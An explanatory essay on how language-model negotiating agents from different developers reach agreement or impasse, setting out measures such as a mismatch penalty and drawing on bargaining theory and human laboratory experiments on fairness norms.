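# Agreement and impasse when language models from different developers bargain with each other

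## Self-play, cross-play and the ways a bargain can fail

In bargaining, two parties try to agree on how to share a gain that neither can have alone. Companies have begun to hand some of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from a firm called Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar products. When both sides delegate, one language model negotiates with another, and the two may come from different developers. Before today's models existed, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) raised the concern that two companies might separately train systems to negotiate for them, deploy them without coordinating, and find that the systems follow incompatible norms about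 what counts as a reasonable agreement.

Suppose two firms each need a batch of packaging film. Each can buy a batch alone for $500, but a wholesaler offers both together for $900, so the firms save a total of $100 if their purchasing agents can agree on how to split the bill. One agent runs on a GPT model from OpenAI and the other on a Qwen model from Alibaba. If the two models have different ideas of a fair split, or different habits of haggling, the firms may lose some or all of the $100. The question is whether they lose more than two firms whose agents both run on GPT, or both on Qwen.

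### What a deal is worth

A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal beyond its outside option, meaning what it would receive with no deal. Negotiation courses call the outside option the BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a test of language models on cases adapted from business-school courses, write the surplus of party i as s_i = u_i − b_i, where u_i is the value of the deal to that party and b_i the value of its outside option. In the film example the outside option is a $500 purchase, so a firm that pays $450 of the joint bill has a surplus of 50. The two surpluses together can reach 100. (Adding them assumes a common unit, which dollars supply.)

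An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though a deal could have benefited both sides. If the wholesaler had asked for $1,050, no division of the bill would have left both firms better off, and walking away would have been right. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes cases where no deal would benefit both sides and counts any agreement in them as a failure.

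Three measures recur in the experiments. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a valid deal. Efficiency is the joint surplus the parties realize divided by the maximum possible. Discounted efficiency also accounts for delay. Liang and Xu multiply each side's profit by δ^(τ−1), where τ is the round in which the parties agree and the discount factor δ is the fraction of value that remains after each further round. Two language models complete a round in seconds, so δ seldom represents a real loss from waiting. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

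Average surplus also depends on whether it includes failed negotiations. Counting them as zero measures what an agent gains per negotiation, while leaving them out measures the quality of the deals it closes. For a single agent, Zhang and colleagues express the first average as the agreement rate times the average surplus per closed deal. A pair that closes 80% of its negotiations at 90 therefore averages 72, the same as a pair that closes all of them at 72, even though the first pair fails more often and the second gets less from each deal.

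### Five ways to lose value

The table shows these measures for five failures in the film example. The discount factor is 0.9, and every deal except the late one is reached in round one.

| Failure | Case | Deal? | Efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Each agent insists on 60 of the 100, and both firms buy alone | No | 0% | 0% |
| Late deal | The agents split the saving equally, but only in round three | Yes | 100% | 81% |
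| Value nobody claims | Each agent commits $460 without seeing the other's figure, and the wholesaler keeps the extra $20 | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Inefficient terms | The agents settle on a smaller joint order that saves only $70 | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| A loss for one side | One firm agrees to pay $520 of the $900, the other $380 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The risk of leaving value unclaimed arises mostly when both sides name a figure at the same time, as in the Nash demand game, one of 38 games used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). When the parties take turns making offers that each divide the whole amount, an accepted offer leaves nothing unclaimed. Terms can be inefficient only if the parties negotiate something besides price. Price alone divides a fixed total, but a bad choice of quantity, delivery date or bonus reduces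 the total.

In the loss-making deal, the surpluses are −20 and 120. The sum is still 100 and all three measures look perfect, but the firm that pays $520 would have done better to buy alone. This shows up only if each side's surplus is checked separately against zero. Zhu and colleagues record whether each deal respects the outside options, and Liang and Xu count the deals in which either party's expected profit is negative.

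Four of the five failures in the table can occur even when the agreement rate is 100%, so a study that reports only how often mixed pairs close a deal covers only one of the five. For negotiations between copies of the same model, Liang and Xu report an agreement rate of 98.9%, but an efficiency of 95.4% and a discounted efficiency of 66.2%.

The table omits unequal division because it is not waste. If one firm saves $80 and the other $20, the joint surplus is $100, the same as after an equal split. Negotiation teachers distinguish creating value from claiming it, and a lopsided split concerns claiming. The split matters a good deal to anyone choosing a vendor, and it can lead to waste when an agent refuses an offer because it looks unfair. But that loss is already counted as an impasse or a delay, so including the inequality would count it twice.

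When the two sides have different discount factors, discounted efficiency also depends on how they split the profit. In one of Liang and Xu's conditions, each further round multiplies the buyer's profit by 0.4 and the seller's by 0.9. If the two sign a deal worth 100 in round two and the buyer gets 80, the discounted total is 0.4 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 50. If the buyer gets 20, the total is 0.4 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 80. The split alone changes discounted efficiency by 30 points, so comparing mixed and matched pairs on this measure is safest when both sides have the same discount factor.

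### Which pairs to compare

Self-play is bargaining between two instances of the same model. The instances share no memory during the negotiation; each sees its own instructions and whatever the other sends. Zhu and colleagues call this mirror-play. Cross-play is bargaining between two different models. The term comes from work on game-playing agents, where Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it for pairing separately trained agents to see whether they could cooperate.

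Cross-family play is cross-play between models from different developers. Many experiments do not separate it from cross-play in general. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), for example, included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alongside models from Google, Anthropic and Cohere. A negotiation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is cross-play but not cross-family play, since OpenAI made both. Averaging over all mixed pairs in such a pool makes it impossible to tell whether any trouble comes from pairing different developers' models or merely from pairing different models.

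Separating these takes all three kinds of pair. Liang and Xu come close. They run nine models in self-play, pair OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and pair the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba across developers. But their same-developer pair combines a stronger model with a weaker one, while their cross-developer pairs are all flagships, so the two groups differ in more than the developer.

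Davidson and colleagues point out that self-play results alone can overstate or understate how well a model bargains. A model that concedes readily may do well against a copy of itself, which also concedes, but badly against a model that takes advantage. A model that does poorly against itself may still beat weaker opponents.

### The mismatch penalty

To say that a mixed pair does worse, one has to say worse than what. Comparing it with the better model's self-play is unfair, because the weaker partner would lower the result even if the two got along perfectly. The natural yardstick is the average of both self-play results. Let V be the average joint surplus, with impasses counted as zero, and let the two letters name the models in roles one and two, for example buyer and seller. Then

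mismatch penalty = ½(V_AA + V_BB) − ½(V_AB + V_BA)

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction, self-play minus cross-play averaged over both role orders, for agents that share a reward. They take a large gap as a sign that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions learned in training. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly compare mixed pairs of language models with the average of the two same-model pairs, on puzzles where each model sees half the information.

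Here is an invented case with a maximum surplus of 100, in which model B is the weaker bargainer.

| | A in role two | B in role two |
|---|---|---|
| **A in role one** | 90 | 75 |
| **B in role one** | 65 | 50 |

Replacing A with B lowers the score by 25 points in role one and 15 points in role two, whichever model plays the other role. The penalty is still ½(90 + 50) − ½(75 + 65) = 70 − 70 = 0. This holds whenever each model contributes a fixed amount in each role, because the self-play and cross-play averages then include the same four contributions. Someone who saw only the drop from 90 to 75 might blame a clash between the two models, but the score drops because B bargains badly with everyone.

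If only one cell changes, so that the surplus is 35 instead of 75 when A takes role one and B takes role two, the penalty becomes 70 − ½(35 + 65) = 20. B's weakness no longer explains the result, since two copies of B produce a surplus of 50. Something about pairing A and B in these roles destroys value that neither model destroys when it bargains with its own copy.

The penalty can also be negative. Two copies of a model may insist on the same prize and block each other where a mixed pair would not. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses this to explain a gain from mixing models in Battle of the Sexes, a game whose players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Using discounted rather than undiscounted surplus for V makes the penalty also reflect lost time, while using the agreement rate makes it measure only extra impasses.

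A penalty can be positive without any clash between the models. Suppose B writes an invalid acceptance half the time, A never does, every valid deal is worth 100, and a deal needs a valid acceptance from both sides. Two copies of A then average 100, the mixed pairs 50, and two copies of B 25. The penalty is ½(100 + 25) − 50 = 12.5, all of it due to B's clerical errors. The usual safeguard is to drop models that cannot do the task with a copy of themselves. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 implementations for this reason. Davidson and colleagues set a much lower bar of one agreement in ten self-play attempts, so incompetence could account for a good part of any penalty.

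### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The formula assumes that the four cells differ only in their models. Keeping the task and payoffs the same is easy, but keeping the prompts the same is harder. A model that learns its counterpart is another copy of itself may play differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that this knowledge helps in games where both players should choose the same action and hurts in games where they should choose different ones. If the self-play prompts reveal the counterpart's identity and the cross-play prompts do not, the penalty partly reflects that difference in prompts.

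Experiments also need to balance roles and who moves first, because a seller may have an easier task than a buyer and an opening offer may anchor everything that follows. Davidson and colleagues therefore have each model play both sides and both starting positions, then average the results. Testing only one order can miss behavior that appears in the other. In a resource-trading game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B rejected trade offers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when moving second, but accepted help and then stopped cooperating when moving first.

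The round limit determines which slow negotiations count as impasses. Zhu and colleagues allow six rounds and Liang and Xu allow ten, so a pair that needs eight rounds to agree would count as an impasse only under the shorter limit. Language models choose their words partly at random, and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is, should be the same in every cell (Liang and Xu fix it at 1.0). The amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers should also be the same in every cell.

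Because outcomes vary randomly, each cell also needs many repetitions, especially if impasse is rare. Zhu and colleagues run six negotiations for each ordered pair of different models in a scenario. If one such pair failed 5% of the time, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no failures in six negotiations. Six is enough for ranking models by pooling results over many opponents, as Zhu and colleagues do, but it gives little evidence of how reliably two particular models reach agreement.

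Zhang and colleagues object to all model-against-model tests, because the results mix the skill of the agent under study with the behaviour of its opponent. They test each model against a scripted counterpart whose rules the experimenter knows. This design is better for measuring how well one model negotiates, but it cannot show whether GPT and Qwen will settle with each other, because a mismatch depends on both models.

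## Theory: how different ideas of fairness produce incompatible demands

Game theory offers an explanation for a mismatch penalty that doesn't assume either model is incompetent: the models follow sensible but different rules for dividing a surplus.

Suppose A and B can divide 100 tokens between them. Each token is worth $1 to A and $3 to B, both parties know this, and neither gets anything without an agreement. They cannot pay each other or trade tokens afterwards. An equal split of the tokens gives each party 50, worth $50 to A and $150 to B. An equal split of the money gives A 75 tokens and B 25, worth $75 to each. People could reasonably defend either split.

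Waste is easiest to count in tokens here, because the dollar total also depends on who gets them. That total ranges from $100, if A takes them all, to $300, if B does.

### Every exact division is an equilibrium

In the Nash demand game, A and B each demand a number of tokens without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it asked for and any remainder goes to nobody. Otherwise, both get nothing.

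Suppose A demands 75 tokens and B demands 25. If A alone raised its demand to 76, the total would be 101 and A would get nothing. If A alone lowered its demand to 74, it would get 74. B is in the same position. Neither can gain by changing only its own demand, so the two demands form a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to 50 and 50, or to 99 and 1. In fact, all 101 ways of dividing the 100 tokens into whole numbers are equilibria. Both parties demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, because a party facing a demand for 100 gets nothing whatever it demands.

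*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why economists look for equilibria. If everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all keep believing it. This reasoning rules out a shared belief that A will demand 75 and B will demand 50, but it doesn't help A and B choose among the 101 exact divisions. Two perfectly rational agents can therefore expect different equilibria and both end up with nothing.

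### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to claim shares of $100 under the same rules, and 36 of the 40 claimed $50. His explanation is that some divisions, which he called focal points, stand out, so each player expects the other to expect them.

Another of Schelling's problems resembles the token example, though his sample was small and informal. Two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each writes down a share without talking to the other. If the shares add up to less than $25, each pays the full $25. This is equivalent to the demand game, with each player claiming part of a $25 refund. Of the 10 people given the low income, 7 chose to pay $10, and of the 6 given the high income, 5 chose to pay $15. These shares are in proportion to income, instead of $12.50 each. When Schelling added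 details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to the equal split, so the incomes shifted the focal point only when they weren't mixed in with other facts. A prompt that states what a token is worth to each side could have a similar effect on a language model, and the effect could differ between models.

What stands out also depends on who is looking. People lost on a circular plain may all walk to the middle, Schelling notes, but on an irregular one only someone versed in mathematics would head for the centre of gravity. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put the idea formally by giving each player a salience function, which assigns every equilibrium a number for how strongly it stands out. If both players share one function with a single peak, they both choose the peak. If one player's function peaks at 50/50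 and the other's at 75/25, there is no single focal point for them to find. (In their tests, models from the same family did coordinate better.)

Myerson has an example of how much people can lose when their expectations differ. On two islands, people meet in pairs every day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. When a friendly player meets an aggressive one, the friendly player gets 0 and the other gets 40. People on one island expect friendliness, people on the other expect aggression, and everyone does best by doing what the others on their island expect. A pair with one member from each island would receive 40 in total. Matched pairs receive 100 on one island and 40 on the other, an average of 70, so the mismatch penalty is 30. The islanders are equally rational and have the same preferences, and differ only in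 what they have learned to expect.

### How a population settles on a convention

*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) describes how such an expectation could form. Members of two classes meet at random, and each names a rule. If they name the same rule they follow it, and otherwise they get nothing. Players usually either repeat an earlier choice or pick the rule that does best against the previous period's choices, but occasionally they pick at random.

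Without the random choices, the process can settle only on a convention, a state in which everyone names the same rule, and any rule can become the convention. Enough random choices will eventually move the population from one convention to another. If random choices are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that is hardest to dislodge.

If the only two candidates are 50/50 and 75/25, Young's method predicts that the equal split of tokens lasts longer. When a fraction p of A-players stray from the 75/25 convention to the equal split, a B-player who sticks with the convention averages 25(1 − p), and one who names the equal split averages 50p. B-players therefore switch once p exceeds one third. When a fraction p of B-players stray from the 50/50 convention to 75/25, A-players switch once 75p exceeds 50(1 − p), which requires p above 0.4. The equal split therefore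 takes more strays to break. The $3 value does not matter, because tripling all of B's payoffs leaves B's comparison unchanged.

Young proves more generally that no alternative to the long-run conventions would make every class better off. These conventions also come close to maximizing the satisfaction of the least satisfied class. He measures each class's satisfaction against the best it could get under any rule.

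The proof assumes that any A-player can meet any B-player. Two populations that never meet could settle on different conventions and keep them for a very long time. Young's players also keep learning from each period, whereas a language model with fixed weights brings the same learned habits to every negotiation. Separately trained models could therefore keep making incompatible demands where Young's players would converge. But developers train their models on much of the same human writing, so the models may already share a convention before they meet.

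### Three definitions of a fair division

Economists have also approached the choice from the other end, by listing properties that a good division should have and working out which rule has them. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), began this line of work. The Nash solution follows from four requirements:

- The division wastes nothing.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
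- The units in which each party counts its payoff make no difference.
- Removing options that the rule would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four, and it maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If A gets x tokens, the product is x × 3(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth requirement with one that a party should not end up with less when its possibilities expand. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most $100 and B at most $300, so x/100 must equal 3(100 − x)/300, which again gives x = 50.

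Kalai's egalitarian solution drops the requirement about units and equalizes the gains themselves, so x = 3(100 − x), which gives x = 75. The table also includes the utilitarian rule, which Stastny and colleagues consider in their analysis.

| Rule | What it does | Tokens (A/B) | Dollars (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximizes the product of gains | 50/50 | 50/150 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain | 50/50 | 50/150 |
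| Egalitarian | Equalizes gains | 75/25 | 75/75 |
| Utilitarian | Maximizes the sum of gains | 0/100 | 0/300 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same split here only because the example is so simple. If B could use no more than 60 tokens, the Nash solution would stay at 50/50, because the limit rules out only splits that were not the solution anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to 62.5/37.5, because B's best possible gain would fall from 100 tokens to 60.

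The choice between 50/50 and 75/25 depends on whether one accepts the requirement about units. Its defenders hold that a gain to A and a gain to B can't be compared on a common scale, so tripling the numbers on one side should not change the split. This argument is persuasive when the numbers stand for satisfaction, but less so when both parties receive dollars and one leaves with three times as many as the other.

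One argument for a 50/50 split does not appeal to fairness. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a game. In the version Nash published in 1953, the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. Let h(s) be the probability that demands totaling s tokens are feasible. A chooses its demand x to maximize x·h(x + y), and B chooses its demand y to maximize 3y·h(x + y). The factor 3 does not affect B's best choice, so both parties face the same problem and demand the same number of tokens in equilibrium. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 50. But this works only if each side expects the other to reason in the same way. If A is confident that B will demand only 25, A still does best by demanding 75.

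Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such rules normative disagreement, and they show that it requires some asymmetry between the parties. If a token were worth $1 to both A and B, for example, a 50/50 split would satisfy every rule in the table. They give the example of a game in which two players must choose the same action and receive either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. The utilitarian rule selects 4 and 1, the egalitarian rule selects 2 and 2, and the Nash rule selects a coin toss between the two outcomes.

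### When the two standards meet

Suppose one model always asks for its share under an equal split of tokens, and another always asks for its share under an equal split of money. In the demand game, the four possible pairings claim the following numbers of tokens.

| | Equal-tokens model as B (demands 50) | Equal-money model as B (demands 25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal-tokens model as A (demands 50)** | 100 | 75, with 25 unclaimed |
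| **Equal-money model as A (demands 75)** | 0, because demands total 125 | 100 |

Each model does perfectly with its own copy. The mixed pairs average 37.5 tokens, so the mismatch penalty is 62.5 tokens. Half of the mixed negotiations end in impasse, and the other half reach agreement but miss out on a quarter of the available tokens.

This can happen even when the two standards are close. If one gives role A d more tokens than the other does, the demands total 100 + d in one role order and 100 − d in the other. The penalty is then 100 − ½(100 − d), or 50 + d/2, so a disagreement over a single token produces a penalty of 50.5. The penalty is this large because both sides get nothing when their demands exceed 100 by any amount.

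These figures assume that each model applies the same standard every time. If each copy of a model instead chose between the two standards with equal probability, independently of the other copy, the two would sometimes make incompatible demands, and the model would average 68.75 tokens in self-play.

Differences in toughness produce another pattern. Suppose a tough model demands 60 tokens in either role and a meek one demands 40. Two tough copies demand 120 and get nothing, while two meek copies claim 80, so same-model pairs average 40. A mixed pair claims 100 in both role orders, which makes the mismatch penalty 40 − 100 = −60. The equal-money model is neither tough nor meek, since it demands more than the equal-tokens model as A and less as B.

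### How turn-taking turns a clash into delay

When the parties take turns making offers, a refusal costs time instead of ending the game. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved this game for two self-interested players who know each other's payoffs and can keep making offers for ever. Let δ₁ be the discount factor of the party who makes the first offer and δ₂ that of the other party. Write x for the share the first party keeps when it proposes and y for the share the second party keeps when it proposes. A proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting now and proposing one round later, which gives two equations:

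1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving them gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer keeps 0.1/0.19, or 52.6% of the tokens. The division approaches 50/50 as both parties become more patient, and the $3 value again does not affect it. Unequal patience changes the division far more. A first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 93.75% against a party with a factor of 0.4. If the less patient party proposes first instead, it keeps 15.6%.

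Rubinstein's players agree in the first round, so the prospect of delay affects the terms but no delay occurs. This requires each side to know what the other will accept, and two agents with different standards of fairness do not know this. Suppose A, the equal-money model, opens with 75/25. B, the equal-tokens model, refuses and proposes 50/50 in round two. A refuses and offers the midpoint, 62.5/37.5, in round three, and B accepts. Schelling observed that such offers often close a negotiation, because the midpoint between two positions is itself a focal point.

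As with the late deal in the film example, settling in round three at a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 81% of the value, so the clash loses the other 19%. Both refusals were reasonable given what each side expected. B turned down 25 because it expected 50 a round later, which was worth 45 when it refused. A turned down 50 because it expected 62.5 a round later, which was worth 56.25. Counted in round-one tokens, A ends up with 50.6 and B with 30.4. Both would have had 50 if A had opened with an equal split, so A gained only 0.6 tokens by holding out, while B lost 19.6.

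When the roles are reversed, the equal-tokens model, now A, proposes 50/50, and the equal-money model accepts because 50 tokens is twice what its fairness rule would give it. The average mismatch penalty is 9.5 tokens on discounted surplus and zero on undiscounted surplus, compared with 62.5 in the demand game. An experiment that lets models take turns could therefore miss most of the disagreement that simultaneous demands would reveal, unless it also records how long the models take to agree.

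### When talk still ends in impasse

Offers and counteroffers help only if somebody gives way, and Schelling's account of commitment explains why a bargainer might commit in advance to not giving way. Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will not pay more than $16,000. A seller who learns of the bet does best to accept $16,000. But if the two negotiate by letter, each might sign a binding commitment before receiving the other's. If those commitments are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred one.

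Schelling adds that delegation makes commitment easier, because a principal can give an agent instructions that the agent cannot change. A language model whose owner has told it to accept no less than 75 tokens is such an agent. However, the tactic works only if the other side can see the instructions. A model's counterpart normally sees only a claim about them, which a flexible model could make just as easily. A standard learned in training can also work as a commitment, if no argument will move the model from it. If both models in the token game are this rigid, they will never agree when the equal-money model plays A and the equal-tokens model plays B, however long they talk. They still agree at once in the opposite roles, so the mismatch penalty is 50.

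An agent that adopts its counterpart's standard would avoid these impasses, but Stastny and colleagues warn that an agent that cooperates under many norms is easier to exploit. A counterpart could claim to hold whichever standard favoured it.

Private information can prevent agreement even when neither side has a fairness standard. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that B can get the equivalent of 60 tokens elsewhere, and only B knows whether it can. A makes a single final offer. To be sure of a deal, A must offer 60 of the 100 tokens and keep 40. If it offers one token, it has a three-in-four chance of keeping 99, for an average of 74.25. A self-interested A therefore makes the low offer, and a quarter of the time B rejects it and the 40 tokens of surplus from a deal are lost. Asking B beforehand would not help much, since a B with no alternative has an incentive to claim one.

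Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better procedures cannot always remove this problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when either might value it more. No procedure that both join willingly and that needs no outside subsidy can guarantee a trade whenever one would benefit both. If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, even the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and it achieves about 84% of the possible surplus. The theorem does not cover the original token game, where both sides know the values and know that any agreement is better than none.

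Private information can cause many impasses without causing a mismatch penalty, because two copies of one model face the same uncertainty as a mixed pair. This holds unless the models differ in how they bluff or how far they believe each other. Private information also makes the equal-money standard harder to apply. If only B knows what a token is worth to B, B can report $1 instead of $3 and receive 50 tokens instead of 25. An equal split of tokens doesn't require B to report a value.

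A deadline can bring back the demand game after any amount of discussion. An American Economic Association article recounts Schelling's view that focal points can still matter when talks come down to a last-second decision by each side. In the token game, suppose each party must finally hold to its own standard or accept the other's, without seeing the other's choice. A chooses between demanding 75 and 50, and B between 50 and 25. If both hold, they get nothing. In two equilibria one side holds and the other yields, but each side prefers a different one. If they have no shared expectation about who will yield, the remaining equilibrium is random, with A yielding with probability one half and B with probability two thirds. Both hold one time in six, and both yield one time in three, which leaves 25 tokens unclaimed. The average total is 75 tokens, even though neither party is irrational or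 bound to its position.

If the deadline instead lets one side make a final offer that the other can only accept or reject, a self-interested responder accepts anything better than its outside option. An impasse then occurs only if the responder would rather have nothing than a share it considers unfair, or if the proposer misjudges what the responder will accept.

### Predictions that experiments can test

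Several of these accounts can explain a low agreement rate in mixed pairs, but they predict different results for matched pairs and when the experimenter changes the game.

| Account | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different fairness standards | Agree | Fail or stall in one role order | Make tokens worth the same to both sides, and the trouble should disappear |
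| Different toughness | Two tough copies clash | Simultaneous demands fit together better than the matched pairs' average | Swap the roles, and the tough model should still demand more |
| Private information | Sometimes fail | Fail about as often | Reveal both outside options, and failures should become rarer |
| Shared equal-split norm | Agree | Agree | Change the developer, and nothing should happen |

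Varying the discount factors distinguishes models that calculate their own interest from models that follow a fixed norm. With discount factors of 0.9 for the proposer and 0.4 for the responder, Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer nearly 94 tokens. Models that follow an equal-split norm would still propose 50.

If every model asks for half the tokens, the theory predicts no mismatch penalty, even between models that come from different developers and write differently. Their claims in the demand game would total 100 in both role orders, and the first proposal would succeed in alternating offers. But the models must also agree on what to split equally. Two models that both endorse an equal split can still demand a total of 125 tokens if one counts tokens and the other counts dollars. An experiment in which both sides value every token alike cannot detect this difference, so near-perfect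 agreement on splitting $100 in cash does not show how the same models would divide goods they value differently.

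## Evidence from human bargainers and trained game-playing agents

In 1975 Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested something like the token example on people. They asked ten pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs agreed to split the chips 40 to 20 so that each player received 40 cents, as Roth and Malouf (1982) recount in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. The students sat at the same table and knew what a chip was worth to each of them. Experiments in which people bargained through computer terminals produced less uniform results.

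### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

In Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own cash prize. If the players did not agree in time, neither got anything. Nash's theory is hard to test because its solution depends on how each player feels about risk. The tickets avoid this problem because each player can end up only with the prize or with nothing, so more tickets are always better, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Nash's solution is then a 50/50 split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

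In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, the same ratio as the token values in the theory section. Equalizing expected winnings therefore required giving 75% of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize. The eight pairs whose members knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets on average, a split of roughly 67 to 33. Few pairs may have been near that average, because Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements formed two clusters, one around equal tickets and the other around equal expected winnings.

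Another game tested the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both prizes were $1, but the rules limited one player to 60 tickets, which the solution predicts should move the split to 62.5/37.5. Players who knew both prizes split the tickets about 51 to 49 on average, so the limit had little effect on them.

A follow-up experiment stated the prizes in chips, which each player could exchange for cash at a personal rate. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains that players could make the same bargaining moves whether they knew the other side's prize in chips or in dollars. Yet players who knew only the number of chips divided the tickets about equally, because people recognized equal money as a standard but not equal chips. If language models have picked up this habit from human writing, an experiment that rewards them with "points" could miss a conflict that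 would appear with dollars.

### What the players know and how often they fail to agree

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested which player's knowledge produced the second cluster. One player in each pair could win $20 and the other $5, so equal expected winnings meant 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. All players knew their own prize. The experimenters varied which players also knew the other's prize, and whether the instructions told both players who knew what. When the instructions did not, players were told only that their counterpart might or might not know their prize.

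Agreements clustered at a 20/80 split of the tickets only when the $5 player knew both prizes. A $20 player had no reason to bring up a standard that would leave them with 30 fewer tickets than an even split. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that when both players knew that only the $20 player had seen both prizes, most $20 players refused to reveal theirs. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for half the tickets. People used fairness standards to coordinate, but they also chose which ones to mention.

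*Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the percentage of negotiations that ended without a deal.

| Who knew both prizes | Arrangement public | Arrangement private |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Making a second standard available raised the failure rate mainly when players were unsure what the other side knew. When each player knew what the other had been told, 14% of pairs failed to agree if neither player knew both prizes, and 17% failed if both did. When this information was private, the same change raised the failure rate from 8% to 26%. Pairs failed most often when a $5 player who knew both prizes faced a $20 player who did not. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, but Roth points out that the $5 player could not tell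 this doubt from a bargaining ploy.

The $5 players had little reason to back down. In the private conditions, $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets when they reached a deal but reached fewer deals. These effects cancelled out for them, but the $20 players ended up worse off.

In the theory section's deadline game, each player finally either holds to its own standard or yields. If the standards are 50/50 and 20/80, then in the equilibrium where both players randomize, the $20 player holds with probability 0.375 and the $5 player with probability 0.6. Both hold 22.5% of the time, so they fail to agree at a rate between the 17% and 26% observed when both players knew both prizes. Crawford describes a model by Roth that uses equilibria of this type. The model came close to the observed rates, but a later, larger experiment showed that it did not fully explain how they vary. A clash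 between these two standards also cannot explain why 8% and 14% of pairs failed to agree when neither player knew both prizes.

### Groups with different expectations

These experiments drew players from a common pool and did not sort them by the standard they held, so they cannot be used to estimate a mismatch penalty. Roth and Schoumaker came closer by giving groups of students different experiences. The prizes were $40 and $10. Both players made their demands simultaneously. If the demands were incompatible, each player chose either to repeat their own demand or to accept the other's offer.

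Students in two of the three groups played 15 games against a computer program that they believed was another person. The program steered one group towards equal expected winnings, which meant a 20/80 split of the tickets, and the other towards an equal split. Students in the third group, the control, played each other from the start. All three groups then played ten more games within their own group, and each student saw how the opponent had recently behaved.

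The groups kept their separate conventions. In games that ended in agreement, $40 players averaged 27.3 tickets in the 20/80 group, 49.7 in the 50/50 group and 43.2 in the control group. The averages in the two trained groups did not drift significantly over the ten games. Players failed to agree in 9 of 50 games in each trained group and in 15 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

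Roth and Schoumaker's experiment shows that different conventions can last in separate groups under the same rules, but they never paired students from the two trained groups with each other. If they had, a $40 player used to getting 50 tickets and a $10 player used to getting 80 might have demanded 130 between them. If the groups had swapped roles, the demands might have totalled only 70.

### Fairness judgments that favour one's own side

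People with the same information and the same general idea of fairness can also disagree because each applies that idea in their own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this self-serving bias and concludes that it is an important cause of impasse.

In one series of experiments, pairs of students played the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same case file, and each privately estimated a fair settlement before negotiating. In a version published in 1995, 28% of pairs failed to settle when the students learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. The facts and payoffs were the same, so the difference probably comes from how people read evidence once they know which side they are on. Babcock and Loewenstein also report that correcting this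 bias reduced impasses, and that they found the same bias in a field study of Pennsylvania school boards and teachers' unions.

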